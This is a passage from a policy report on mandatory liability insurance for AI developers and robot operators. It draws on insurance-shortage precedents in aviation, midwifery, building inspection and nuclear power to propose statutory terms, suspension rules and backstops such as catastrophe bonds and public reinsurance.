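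Each airline kept only $50 million of cover that insurers could not cancel, while the industry thought it needed $1.5 billion per incident, FlightGlobal reports. Airports and aircraft leasing companies required more than $50 million, so flights could have stopped even where no statute required insurance, as Wastnage explained at the time. Insurers offered replacement policies, but Air France calculated that they would raise its insurance costs tenfold, according to Insurance Journal (2001).

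Governments acted before the notice ran out or soon after. European Union countries agreed to guarantee the missing cover. The United States insured its airlines' third-party war risks above $50 million for six months. In March 2002, it extended this cover by two months while it studied the private market (Insurance Journal, 2002). It also reimbursed 183 airlines a total of $68 million for higher premiums, according to GAO's *Aviation Assistance*.

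More extensions followed, including a law that continued the cover into 2003 and capped an airline's third-party liability at $100 million, according to FlightGlobal. Private insurers resumed covering some European airlines, including British Airways and KLM, with $1 billion per incident (Liability Risk and Insurance, *Airline insurance available*). But the American programme, an emergency measure meant to last six months, was still running 13 years later, in 2014. That year, the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* described a proposal to narrow the programme, which would restore full cover for 90 days after a widespread disruption of the market.

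Of these cases, the airline case best shows what might follow a sudden AI disaster, because a single event made insurers reconsider every customer at once, including airlines that had done nothing wrong.

However, airlines have limited power to prevent terrorist attacks, so public cover probably had little effect on how careful they were. An AI developer has far more control over whether its model causes harm, and would have much less reason to be careful if the government insured it on the same terms. The American government could also start quickly because it expanded an existing war-risk programme. A legislature that began designing cover only after an AI accident would take longer.

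### Two answers for midwives

Australia and the United Kingdom both require midwives to have insurance or similar cover, and independent midwives in both countries struggled to get it for births. The two countries' regulators responded in almost opposite ways.

Australia's insurance requirement took effect on 1 July 2010, when no insurer offered a suitable policy for home births with a private midwife. The law temporarily exempted these births. Governments kept extending the exemption, and no suitable policy had appeared by 2025, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law Professional Indemnity Insurance Regulation 2025 Explanatory Statement* (2025). The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Professional indemnity insurance arrangements* gives the exemption's end date as 31 December 2026, 16 and a half years after the requirement took effect.

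The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Safety and quality guidelines for privately practising midwives* explains that midwives had to follow safety and quality guidelines to qualify for the exemption, and that the Board checks compliance through audits. These rules replaced some of the supervision an insurer might have provided, but not the compensation it would have paid. A family whose baby was injured during an exempt birth could sue, but the midwife might be unable to pay.

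The market was probably too small to attract insurers. Only 1,117 women in Australia gave birth at home in 2021, according to the Australian College of Midwives' *Consultation on expanding eligibility under the MPIS for low-risk homebirths* (2024). The government eventually added low-risk home births to its own indemnity scheme for midwives. The new cover began on 1 July 2025, according to Professional Indemnity Insurance Online, a broker's site.

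The UK has required all healthcare professionals to have indemnity cover since 2014. About 80 independent midwives relied on a scheme run by the company Lucina. In January 2017 their regulator announced that the scheme did not have enough money to settle a large claim, such as one for a baby with a brain injury (NMC (2017)). The regulator's decision dated from 20 December, which gave the midwives three weeks to declare that they had appropriate cover for their work and would not rely on the scheme. Those who did not would come off the register by 10 January (Nursing in Practice describes the terms).

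Such a small scheme is fragile even if its contributions match the average cost of claims. Suppose 80 midwives attend 20 births each a year, and one birth in 5,000 leads to a claim for £6 million. The scheme would face about one claim every three years on average, so each midwife would have to pay in £24,000 a year. If a claim came at the end of the first year, the fund would hold only £1.92 million, so the scheme would need a reinsurer or a large starting reserve.

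Some of the midwives challenged the decision in the High Court and lost, according to CMS, the regulator's lawyers. The judge accepted that a very large claim was unlikely but thought the risk was real. *IMs and insurance* (Greenfield, 2017), an article for a maternity campaign group, reports that many women lost the midwife they had chosen.

Australia protected women's access to midwives but left injured families at risk of going uncompensated, while the UK rejected a scheme that might not have been able to pay the compensation it promised. A small AI developer could face either response. It might also join a mutual with few members, whose finances would resemble Lucina's, but with much larger sums. The Australian approach suits AI only if a regulator can write and audit effective safety rules, and there is much less experience to draw on for this in frontier AI than in midwifery, which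 has a long history.

### Building inspectors after Grenfell

In England and Wales, builders could choose a private inspector instead of the local authority to check that their work met building regulations. Private inspectors needed professional and public liability insurance under a government-approved scheme. In 2017 there were three such schemes, one of which insured only its owner's inspection company, according to the UK Government's *Revised Criteria for Schemes of insurance for AIs* (2017), where "AIs" means approved inspectors.

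The fire at Grenfell Tower in London that June made insurers much more cautious about construction. At the end of 2018 the insurer behind one of the two schemes open to other firms withdrew. One large inspection company, Aedis, went into liquidation after failing to renew its cover, and by July 2019 three inspectors responsible for more than 5% of live building projects had stopped trading. Insurance Times reported that the inspectors' trade association warned the total would reach 15 by the end of October. The association was lobbying for easier insurance terms, so its forecast is weaker evidence than the closures themselves.

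An approved inspector without insurance had to hand its projects back to the local authority (LABC's *Can Approved Inspectors continue without the required insurance?* sets out the procedure), so construction could continue if the authority had enough staff. No public body could take over a frontier developer's models in this way.

The government loosened the duty three years later, allowing inspectors to buy their insurance on the open market from 28 July 2022 (Stone and Carrington, *Building Inspector Insurance And Its New Relaxed Rules*, 2022). They still need cover to stay on the professional register. The change made insurance easier to arrange, but Law360's *Approved Inspectors’ Insurance After Grenfell* (2022) notes that it shortened the period of cover after an inspector stops work and left gaps in homeowners' protection.

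Policies had also come to cover less. Griffiths & Armour's *Approved Inspectors Professional Indemnity Scheme Update 2022* (2022), from the broker that ran the surviving scheme, told customers that a new retroactive date removed cover for fire-safety problems in past projects. Insurers had made this date a condition of renewal. Inspectors stayed in business but lost cover for the kind of harm that Grenfell had made people worry about.

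These inspectors resemble the independent verification organisations that the FRONTIER Act would license to audit AI developers. Both depend on liability cover for their judgements about other people's work, and a single disaster could make insurers avoid the whole profession. Connecticut's pilot scheme for such auditors, and any later scheme, would be safer if a public body could take over their work.

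The government instead backed an insurance scheme for the professionals who assess the outside walls of existing blocks of flats, whose reports mortgage lenders wanted to see. It closed the scheme once private insurers were offering better terms. Gary Strong of the surveyors' professional body writes that policies already sold will continue on their original terms. Public cover can therefore end when the shortage does, though it tended to last in the other cases.

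### Sorting the outcomes

Most of the cases involved more than one response, and the response often changed over time.

| Outcome | Where it happened | How long it took or lasted | Effect on firms | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Waste sites; UK midwives; some building inspectors | From three weeks' notice for the midwives to a year for the waste sites | Smaller firms had most trouble with insurance | Less new harm, but no new money for past harm |
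| Postponement | Smaller owners of fuel tanks | A year at a time | Stayed open | Relied on the owner or a state fund |
| Exemption | Australian midwives | 16 and a half years | Carried on under safety rules | Relied on the midwife's own money |
| Easier terms | Waste sites, from 1986; building inspectors, in 2022 | One to three years after the crisis | Helped those still in business | Depended on the new security or policy |
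| New private supply | Oil tankers | Six months from the final rule | Kept trading | Gained a guarantor to claim from |
| Public cover | Airlines; fuel tanks; Australian home births | Days for airlines, 15 years for home births | Kept operating | Kept protection, partly at taxpayers' risk |

Much of the difference seems to come from how quickly the public would feel a shutdown. Governments rescued airlines within days and gave filling stations extra years, but they let waste sites and about 80 midwives stop. The danger of the activity explains less, since regulators treated the same kind of birth in opposite ways. Governments would probably rescue a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users, but probably not a small firm with a few hospital customers.

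Relief also tended to last longer than planned. Australia's exemption and America's airline cover both began as temporary measures, but governments kept renewing them because ending them would have brought the original problem back. Only the tanker owners and the wall assessors ended up with a private market that clearly met the need, and in both cases insurers understood the risk reasonably well.

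### What a list of crises leaves out

These cases cannot show how often insurers stop selling compulsory coverage. They are easy to find because something went wrong and a legislature, court or newspaper looked into it. GAO, for example, studied pollution insurance because members of Congress had heard complaints about it. Insurers renew millions of compulsory car policies without prompting a similar report, so a drafter who read only the cases above would greatly overestimate how often mandates lose their insurers.

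The selection of cases can also understate the harm done when insurance is unavailable. If a legislature drops a proposed duty because nobody will insure it, there is no failed mandate to study, and a firm that never starts because it cannot find cover is not counted as a closure. Slow reductions in cover, such as the retroactive date in the inspectors' policies, also attract less attention than dramatic rescues, but they may be the most likely way for AI mandates to fail.

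The seven cases are also not independent. The shortages of cover for waste sites and fuel tanks date from the American liability crisis of the mid-1980s, and the two British cases involve similar law. Five of the seven come entirely from wealthy English-speaking countries whose governments could afford to step in. The airline case extended beyond those countries, but the European governments that guaranteed cover could afford it too. The tanker case concerns access to an American market that shipowners could not easily give up.

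A legislature could get a better estimate by listing every duty to hold liability insurance in its country and checking how many lost most of their insurers over, say, 30 years. It should check uneventful cases as carefully as famous ones, and separately count the duties that cover a new technology or require unusually high limits. A duty to insure AI would belong in that smaller group, where the failure rate is probably higher.

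## Choosing the terms of the duty

Most of the regulators in these cases had to improvise after insurers had left. Drafters can settle many of these questions in advance, but they can't choose the strictest version of every clause, because nearly every term that protects victims gives insurers another reason not to sell coverage. The law should therefore specify which protections can be relaxed in an insurance shortage, and how far.

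### How much cover to require

The simplest clause sets a fixed amount, such as "a frontier developer must hold $1 billion of cover". Developers can plan for that amount, and a regulator can easily check that they hold it. But if insurers will sell only $300 million of cover, every developer is in breach, however careful it is.

A legislature can instead scale the required sum to the risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a company that launches rockets must be able to pay for the "maximum probable loss". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chooses a very small probability, then calculates the sum so that claims have only that chance of exceeding it. This is not the maximum possible loss, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility*.

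The amount of cover required depends largely on what chance of a shortfall the legislature accepts. Suppose a developer's yearly losses have a 1% chance of exceeding $100 million and a 0.05% chance of exceeding $2 billion. A legislature that accepts a 1-in-100 chance of a shortfall would require $100 million of cover, and one that accepts only a 1-in-2,000 chance would require $2 billion. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) recommended that the FAA relax its standard from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. The committee's members came from the aerospace and aviation industries, which would save on premiums. They also complained that the FAA had refused them full access to its contractor's reports. That complaint is fair, since a firm that can't see the calculation can't redesign its product to lower the result.

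Scaling the insurance limit to the risk works for rockets because engineers can simulate where debris would fall. It also worked for small fuel tanks, where EPA had enough evidence to set a limit that would cover about 99% of claims. Nobody can yet estimate a 1-in-2,000 loss from a frontier model with similar confidence, so a scaled limit suits delivery robots better than frontier models.

The third method ties the limit to what insurers will sell. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, operators of large power reactors must carry the most private insurance "available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". Space law combines this method with scaling. Under *Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), a launch company never needs more third-party cover than the lesser of $500 million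 and the most available on the world market at a reasonable cost.

Tying the required limit to the cover available lets firms comply with the law when insurers cut back, but it leaves victims with less insurance to claim against. If available cover falls from $1 billion to $300 million, the victims of a $1 billion accident must seek the other $700 million from the developer's own assets.

Nuclear law also caps a large reactor's liability at the financial protection it must carry, and anyone drafting an AI liability law should not copy this by accident. Under such a cap, the developer in the example would no longer owe the $700 million, even if it could easily pay. Nuclear victims are less exposed because other reactor owners contribute after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total available at about $16.3 billion.

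Tied limits can also rise. The American Nuclear Society reports that the required private cover rose from $450 million to $500 million per large reactor in January 2024. But the regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR, sets a fixed dollar amount, so if insurers cut back, reactor owners would presumably have to wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend it.

"Reasonable cost" is the weak point of any tied limit. The launch committee found no clear definition of the term and proposed asking what a prudent person in a competitive business would pay. Under this test, a premium would be unreasonable if it made a company uncompetitive in the global launch market. Using the test for AI would be a mistake, because a reckless developer with thin profits could use its own high insurance quotes to argue for a lower limit.

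A better test would use the price insurers charge a typical developer for each extra layer of cover. The committee noted that the price per dollar of cover can rise steeply as a limit approaches the market's capacity. The prices below are invented for illustration.

| Layer of cover | Normal year | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million | 6% of the layer | 10% |
| Next $300 million | 10% | 20% |
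| Next $500 million | 25% | Not on sale |

If the law defined a reasonable price as at most 12% of a layer, developers would need $500 million of insurance in the normal year, costing $42 million. In the shortage they would need $200 million, costing $20 million. An insurer that knew the ceiling might quote just below it, so the regulator would need to review the percentage regularly.

The best clause for a frontier developer probably combines a fixed total with a tied amount of insurance:

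> A developer must hold $1 billion of financial security. It must insure as much of this amount as insurers will cover at reasonable cost and provide the rest in another accepted form.

When insurers withdraw, a rich developer has to set aside more of its own money, and victims lose nothing. The suspension power described below is needed for developers that can't do this.

### Which harms and which firms

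The duty should name the harms a policy must cover. For a frontier developer, the clause could list death, injury, property damage, and financial loss to outsiders whose computers an AI system enters without permission. Insurers can then price the listed harms, and a regulator can check the policy against the list. The list may omit new kinds of harm, so a regulator should be able to add them from the next renewal.

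The clause must also specify whom the policy protects. A launch company's policy covers the company and its customers, contractors and subcontractors. An AI developer's policy could also cover the businesses that use its model, so they wouldn't have to insure the same accident separately. But they would all share one limit, and a careless user would pay nothing extra. The eCFR has a simpler rule for fuel tanks whose owner and operator are different firms. Only one of them must show financial security, but both are liable if neither does.

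Parliament suggested investigating whether insurance could attach to the product instead of the responsible person, as car insurance often does. If each delivery robot needed its own policy, a merged company could not run hundreds of robots under a single coverage limit. Per-product insurance would not suit an AI model that serves thousands of businesses from a data centre.

A ceiling on liability may also make insurers more willing to sell. Trout argues that it need not weaken deterrence, because a firm's solvency already limits what it can pay. An insurer's own exposure normally ends at the policy limit, but one reason it may still want a ceiling is that it can owe more if it handles a settlement in bad faith, a liability that the US fuel-tank statute expressly preserves. A ceiling on the firm's liability limits that risk, but it leaves victims undercompensated when a solvent firm causes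 a larger loss.

Thresholds can spare small firms, but revenue is a poor basis for them because a firm with little to lose has the weakest reason to be careful. Nuclear rules instead base the required cover on the size of the hazard. Some small reactors need only $2.5 million, a two-hundredth of the private cover a large one needs. EPA's *Underground Storage Tanks Containing Petroleum* (1988) required $1 million of cover per accident from most tank owners, but only $500,000 from firms that did not sell or produce petrol and handled no more than 10,000 gallons a month. EPA expected the lower requirement to let insurers write more policies.

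A threshold for compulsory robot insurance could depend on the robots' weight and speed and on how many a firm uses. Some firms would split up or change equipment to stay below it. Owners of underground tanks warned EPA that small businesses would move their tanks above ground to escape the rules. EPA replied that this was not necessarily a problem if the new tanks met local requirements. An AI regulator should welcome a switch to lighter robots, but it should count robots under common ownership together so that firms can't avoid the duty by splitting up.

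### Proof that does not fail with the firm

Accepting several forms of security lets firms keep complying with the law when one form disappears. But a long list can overstate firms' options, because they may be unable to obtain some of the forms it includes. EPA expected only a few tank owners to be able to obtain surety bonds, in which a company promises to pay if the owner does not, or letters of credit, in which a bank makes the promise. It accepted both anyway to avoid ruling out anything that might work. The FAA's rules also allow alternatives to insurance, but the launch committee complained that in practice the agency presumed against them and made companies justify using them.

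| Form of security | How it can fail | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Exclusions, cancellation or the insurer's insolvency | Set minimum terms |
| Letter of credit or bond | The provider demands collateral, or the promise expires | Let the regulator collect the money before expiry |
| Guarantee from another company | The guarantor's fortunes depend on the firm's | Test the guarantor's finances separately |
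| Captive | Its assets are mainly promises from its owner | Count only outside reinsurance and assets the owner can't withdraw |
| Balance-sheet test | The accident that leads to claims also ruins the firm | Require assets several times the possible claim |
| Money in a locked account | Few firms can spare it | Release it promptly when the risk ends |

The rule must count the assets and reinsurance that back a policy, rather than the amount stated on the certificate. If a captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, issues a $1 billion policy but has $50 million in safe assets and $200 million of outside reinsurance, a regulator should count the policy as $250 million of security.

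One version of EPA's balance-sheet test for tank owners required a firm's tangible net worth to be at least $10 million and at least six times the yearly sum it had to guarantee. The firm also needed either enough working capital or a good credit rating, and either most of its assets or a large enough amount of them had to be in the United States. Independent auditors had to check its accounts, and the firm failed the test if they expressed any doubt about its survival.

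Under the same multiple, a developer would need $6 billion in tangible net worth to guarantee $1 billion. Tangible net worth excludes assets such as a start-up's brand. EPA also made firms add up all the environmental costs they were guaranteeing this way, so they couldn't pledge the same assets twice. Under that rule, a developer with $8 billion could satisfy one law that required $1 billion, but not two such laws, which would together require $12 billion.

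EPA's test still depended on old figures. A firm had 120 days after its financial year ended to prepare the test, and if it no longer qualified, it had until day 150 to find other security. An AI developer could lose most of its customers within days of a serious accident. A statute should therefore require developers to report any large loss immediately and let the regulator demand a new test.

Guarantees carry a similar danger. EPA did not let a firm combine its own balance sheet with a guarantee from a company in the same consolidated accounts, because both promises might rely on the same money. It accepted guarantees from companies that had a substantial business relationship with the firm, provided they passed the financial test. Under such a rule, a cloud company could guarantee an AI developer's obligations, but if the developer were one of its largest customers, the same disaster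 might weaken both.

### Terms that insurers may resist

A regulator needs power over the wording of policies as well as their limits. The fuel-tank provisions of the U.S. Code let EPA specify which terms, conditions and defences are necessary or unacceptable. An AI statute could use that power to create a closed list of exclusions:

> An insurer may not rely on an exclusion against a victim unless the regulator has listed it.

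EPA's standard wording for guarantees, bonds and letters of credit had five exclusions, including employees' injuries and ordinary vehicle accidents, which kept other kinds of claim from using up the money for leaks. A list of permitted exclusions for AI could include fines and the firm's own losses, but not hacking. Parliament's draft makes the operator of a lower-risk system pay for harm caused when it is hacked if the hacker is untraceable or has no money, and it would be odd to give victims of high-risk systems less protection.

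Insurers might respond to a closed list by refusing to cover risks such as infrastructure failure. The statute could let them exclude such a risk if the developer covers it with another form of security. Victims would still be protected, and insurers would not have to cover losses that might bankrupt them.

Deductibles give the firm a reason to be careful, but an insolvent firm can't pay them. The FAA lets launch companies have deductibles if they place the money in escrow, where victims can still reach it. Escrow is better than making the insurer pay first and then try to recover the deductible from a bankrupt customer.

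Insurers should also be able to penalize a careless firm without denying compensation to its victims. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* suggests remedies such as higher premiums or deductibles when a firm neglects agreed precautions. A mandate could require insurers to use these remedies instead of refusing to pay claims.

Direct claims against the insurer help most when the firm has disappeared. The U.S. Code allows them for fuel tanks only if the owner is in bankruptcy or beyond the courts' reach, and caps them at the amount of security provided. The insurer can raise its customer's defences and its own. This arrangement should worry insurers less than the open-ended guarantee the tanker clubs rejected, but a victim could still lose because the firm lied on its insurance application. An AI statute should bar insurers from using that defence for claims up to the required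 coverage limit, even if premiums rise.

Victims also need a public register to find out whom to claim from. But the memo cites evidence that courts dismissed more securities suits after companies had to disclose their premiums for directors' insurance, perhaps because the information attracted weaker claims. A register could therefore name the insurer and confirm compliance without publishing the full coverage limit.

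Notice before cancellation gives a firm time to find new cover. Launch companies must tell the FAA at least 30 days before reducing or cancelling their security, and need its express approval. But 30 days is too short for an AI firm, since EPA found that an insurance application could take several months. A 90-day rule would help. The insurer should also send the notice to the regulator, so that the regulator can see a shortage forming. In July 1987, for example, one company stopped renewing the policies it wrote for a broker's customers, who had more than 90,000 tanks.

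EPA added a useful safeguard for guarantees, bonds and letters of credit. The regulator could collect the money before the security expired if it suspected a leak and the owner had not replaced the security within 60 days of a cancellation notice. An AI regulator could do the same when it knows of a dangerous fault. Some commenters objected that rules like this would discourage providers. EPA replied that having money ready for clean-ups mattered more than "marginally enhancing the availability of any one mechanism".

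That answer is less persuasive for late claims, because a required term protects nobody if no insurer will sell it. EPA dropped the idea of requiring cover for a year after a tank closed, partly because insurers were unlikely to provide it. Owners already had to inspect the site and clean up any leak before closing the tank. Launch insurance normally runs for only 30 days after the payload separates, by which time any accident should be obvious. Harm from a medical AI model, however, may take years to notice, and no inspection can rule it out.

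An AI policy should therefore cover harm that happens during the policy year if the victim claims within, for example, ten years. Parliament's 30-year limit would protect more people but be harder to insure. After the tenth year, victims would depend on the firm's assets or on public money.

### Starting the duty in stages

EPA introduced its fuel-tank rules in four stages. The financially strongest owners had three months to comply, while owners of single filling stations were among those given 24 months. Insurers needed time to process applications and adapt their policies, and owners needed it to replace leaking tanks. Later, EPA's *Financial Responsibility* listed insurance and state funds as the most common ways to comply. Coverage for a site with three to five upgraded tanks typically cost about $1,000 to $1,500 a year.

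An AI law could likewise begin with the largest developers, which have assets to fall back on, and with machines that insurers already understand. Smaller developers and other operators would follow on fixed dates. The main drawback is that the firms least able to pay their victims would remain uninsured longest, so the law should apply safety rules to them from the start.

A fixed start date for each stage, with a power to suspend the duty, is better than waiting until enough insurers are selling the cover. Insurers have little reason to develop a product that nobody yet has to buy, and firms that prefer to remain uninsured would have a reason to discourage them. EPA rejected a longer delay partly because it would give states and insurers little incentive to create new forms of security.

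### Who can suspend it, and for how long

The fuel-tank statute has the most useful suspension clause for drafters of AI liability bills to copy and improve. EPA may suspend the requirement only if acceptable security is "not generally available" and someone is taking steps to create a replacement, either a group insurer or a state fund. A suspension lasts at most 180 days. EPA may renew it if there has been substantial progress toward forming the group insurer, or if no group insurer is possible and the state can't or won't create a fund.

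The last condition is too generous because it allows repeated suspensions precisely when nobody is working on a solution. An AI statute should allow one renewal and then require a legislative vote.

EPA also never properly tested the clause. It proposed detailed procedures in 1987, but commenters found them too complex, so EPA left them out of the final rule and said it did not intend to use the power until it had written new procedures. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *11 Miss Admin Code Pt 5 Ch 2* (2020), a state copy of the federal rules, still had only the word "Reserved" under "Suspension of enforcement". An AI statute should include the procedure for suspending enforcement, so that a regulator can act in the first week of a shortage.

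The insurance supervisor is the best body to declare a shortage, because it can compel insurers to report what they are selling. It could ask every insurer in the market for the largest limit it offers, its price and its reasons for refusing cover, then check whether firms with good safety records received offers. Congress ordered a similar official study in 1986, of the insurance available to tank owners, according to the U.S. Code. A study takes too long in an emergency, but a yearly one would give the supervisor a baseline.

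An AI safety regulator should choose the substitute safeguards, since an insurance supervisor is unlikely to know whether a model is dangerous. The regulator could require firms to buy whatever smaller amount of coverage is available, report incidents within a day, and delay new training runs or deployments. Firms should also pay what they save on premiums into a locked account for victims. Otherwise an insurance shortage would be cheaper for them than a normal year, and they would have a reason to prolong it.

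### Article 4(4), redrafted

The draft below shows how the clause that Parliament adopted could be written more plainly, with rules for an insurance shortage. In the draft, "the authority" means a national insurance supervisor that consults the AI regulator on safety.

> 1. An operator of a high-risk AI system must be able to pay €3 million for one accident and €6 million for all accidents in a year. Legal costs do not count towards these sums. The authority sets higher sums for an operator whose software or data supports many systems.
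> 2. The operator may use insurance, a letter of credit, money in a locked account, or a guarantee from a financially separate company. One operator may hold security for all operators of a system. If none does, all are in breach.
> 3. A policy must cover all harm for which the operator is liable under this Regulation, including harm after hacking, if the victim claims within ten years. Only exclusions on the authority's list apply.
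> 4. An insurer must give the operator and the authority 90 days' notice before cover ends. If the operator is insolvent, victims may claim from the insurer.
> 5. If operators of one type of system generally cannot buy this cover at reasonable cost, the authority may suspend paragraph 1 for them for 180 days. It may renew the suspension once, if work on new cover has made real progress.
> 6. During a suspension, each operator must hold as much cover as is available at reasonable cost, and at least €1 million of security. It must pay any saving on its normal premium into a locked account for victims, obey the authority's safety conditions and add no new systems.
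> 7. An operator that meets neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 6 must stop running the system when its cover ends.

The delivery robot company from the earlier example has €2 million in revenue and €500,000 in assets. Suppose the stronger terms raise its normal premium from €60,000 to €75,000, and its insurer decides to leave when the policy ends on 31 December. Under these terms, the insurer must tell both the company and the authority by 2 October.

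By December the authority has established that the most cover any insurer will sell a robot operator is €1 million, for €50,000 a year. It suspends the full duty from 1 January to 29 June and makes all delivery robots travel more slowly, which costs the company 5% of its revenue. Over those six months, the company spends €25,000 on insurance and pays €12,500 into the locked account. It still makes a profit of about €42,500, whereas parking the robots would have cost it €600,000.

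| What insurers offer | Parliament's text | The redraft | Available after a €3 million accident under the redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover to every operator | Lawful | Lawful | €3 million |
| At most €1 million to any operator | In breach | Lawful for 180 days, with conditions | About €1.5 million |
| Nothing to any operator | In breach | Must stop | No new accidents if it obeys |
| Full cover to competitors, nothing to this company | In breach | Must stop | No new accidents if it obeys |

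In the second row, the insurer pays €1 million, and the company's own assets and locked account supply the rest. Victims receive about three times what they would if the company ran its robots uninsured, but still only half their loss. In the third row, the company can't provide €1 million of security from €500,000 in assets, so it must park its robots even if they are perfectly safe. It would run out of money in about five months, before the first suspension ended.

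## Adding capacity behind private insurance

The redrafted clause still requires the robot company to stop operating when no insurer will sell it even €1 million of cover. A legislature that wants such firms to keep operating and victims to be paid has to find money elsewhere. It can collect from the industry after an accident, raise money from investors beforehand, or promise public funds.

### Collecting from the industry after an accident

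Bengio, Trout, Weil and CSIS all draw on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law of 1957. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million, roughly 0.2% of the coverage limit. Insurers quoted Trout 6–10% for AI.

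If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These "retrospective premiums" could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge brings the total to the $16.3 billion mentioned earlier. Owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens, so it ties up little capital in normal years. It also doesn't depend on an insurer renewing a policy.

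Collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years because each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service. A federal court must approve a plan for who gets priority before payouts can exceed 15% of the funds.

Nobody has yet had to collect these payments. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families straight away, but the last lawsuit ended only in 2003.

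For large reactors, Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the act provides no source for the money. Some descriptions of the scheme overstate the government's part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC report on silent cover cited earlier, describes the government as a third layer above the industry's. The government guarantees payment only for reactors below 100 megawatts, which stay out of the shared layer. It pays for damage above their private insurance, up to a total of $560 million. A law that copied only the rules for large reactors would create an industry pool with no guaranteed public money behind it.

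Weil suggests a similar pool for harms too large for his insurance mandate. Every frontier developer would pay a share of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. This would make more assets available to pay a court judgment and give each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave. Trout and colleagues also favour the developers' mutual that Trout proposed earlier, and they don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of its capacity.

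### Catastrophe bonds for AI

A catastrophe bond raises money for claims before a disaster happens. Investors put cash into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the cash for claims, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their cash back when the bond ends.

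AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) estimates that the bonds it proposes would have an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want a further four to six times that amount for taking on a new and uncertain risk, which brings the coupon to 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of bonds. The proposal suggests the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, helped by regulation and growing investor confidence.

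The $350–500 million is the total for all five developers, so each would have $70–100 million if they issued separate bonds. That is less than the $300 million of insurance OpenAI reportedly bought. The larger forecast depends on investors trusting a risk index that nobody has built yet. The index would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to its safety practices.

The choice of trigger determines how quickly the bond pays and how well the payment matches the harm.

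| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Matches what the developer owes | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised resources | Pays quickly | May pay without a catastrophe, or miss one |
| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids disputes over which developer was responsible | Weakens each developer's reason to be careful |

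AI Frontiers proposes combining the first two, so that a measurable failure would move the money into escrow and a court finding of liability would release it. This suits an insurance mandate because investors could not take the money back while victims were suing. A regulator should not count a bond as financial security if it pays the developer after a technical failure and lets the developer spend the money on something other than victims' claims.

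A catastrophe bond has the clear advantage that if insurers withdraw in the first year of its three-year term, the cash is still there for the other two. Replacing the bond afterwards could be hard, since the news that frightened insurers might also frighten investors. An AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors could lose money on the bond and their shares at once. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, partly because investors must put up the full amount in cash. Investors also won't buy a bond until someone has assessed the risk.

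### Public reinsurance

Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the government shares insurers' losses. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, although customers need not buy it. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack and losses pass a threshold. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) describes how insurers bear a deductible and a share of the losses above it. The programme is capped at $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could change this figure for AI.

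The duty to offer cover is essential to this model. Reinsurance pays only on policies that an insurer has sold, so cheap public reinsurance for AI would achieve nothing if every general liability policy still excluded AI. A legislature copying the programme would have to require insurers to offer the cover, limit what they can exclude, and require the relevant firms to buy the cover.

Britain's Pool Re began in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had driven reinsurers out of the terrorism market. According to CSIS, the government assembled a mutual reinsurance pool to keep central London insurable. In 2018 Pool Re added cover for physical damage from cyberterrorism. That is a useful precedent for extending a scheme to a digital cause, but much of the harm from an AI system would be financial, and accidents would not qualify as terrorism. Neither scheme would help with most of the harms in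 the AI proposals unless a legislature changed what triggers its coverage.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure AI developers directly. Any developer training a model above a set level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would indemnify the developer against disasters too large for private insurers. The scheme would still work if every private insurer withdrew, because it doesn't involve them. Trout also prefers this approach to reinsurance because the government could charge developers directly for the risk they create.

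The fee would depend on the risk. If experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run would lead to a $500 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $50 million. Trout would get such estimates from a regular survey of independent experts and developers. Respondents would give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty even when nobody can check the answers.

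The theory holds only if respondents expect most others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. A fee set before training could also fail to account for later decisions, such as publishing the model's weights, unless the survey asked about them.

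He would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under its standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of eight developers would get $64 million in total, while a project that received $8 million from a single developer would get no public match. This gives developers a reason to back research that helps all of them, but also a reason to swap contributions, so the scheme would need strong rules against collusion.

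### Compensation funds and assigned-risk pools

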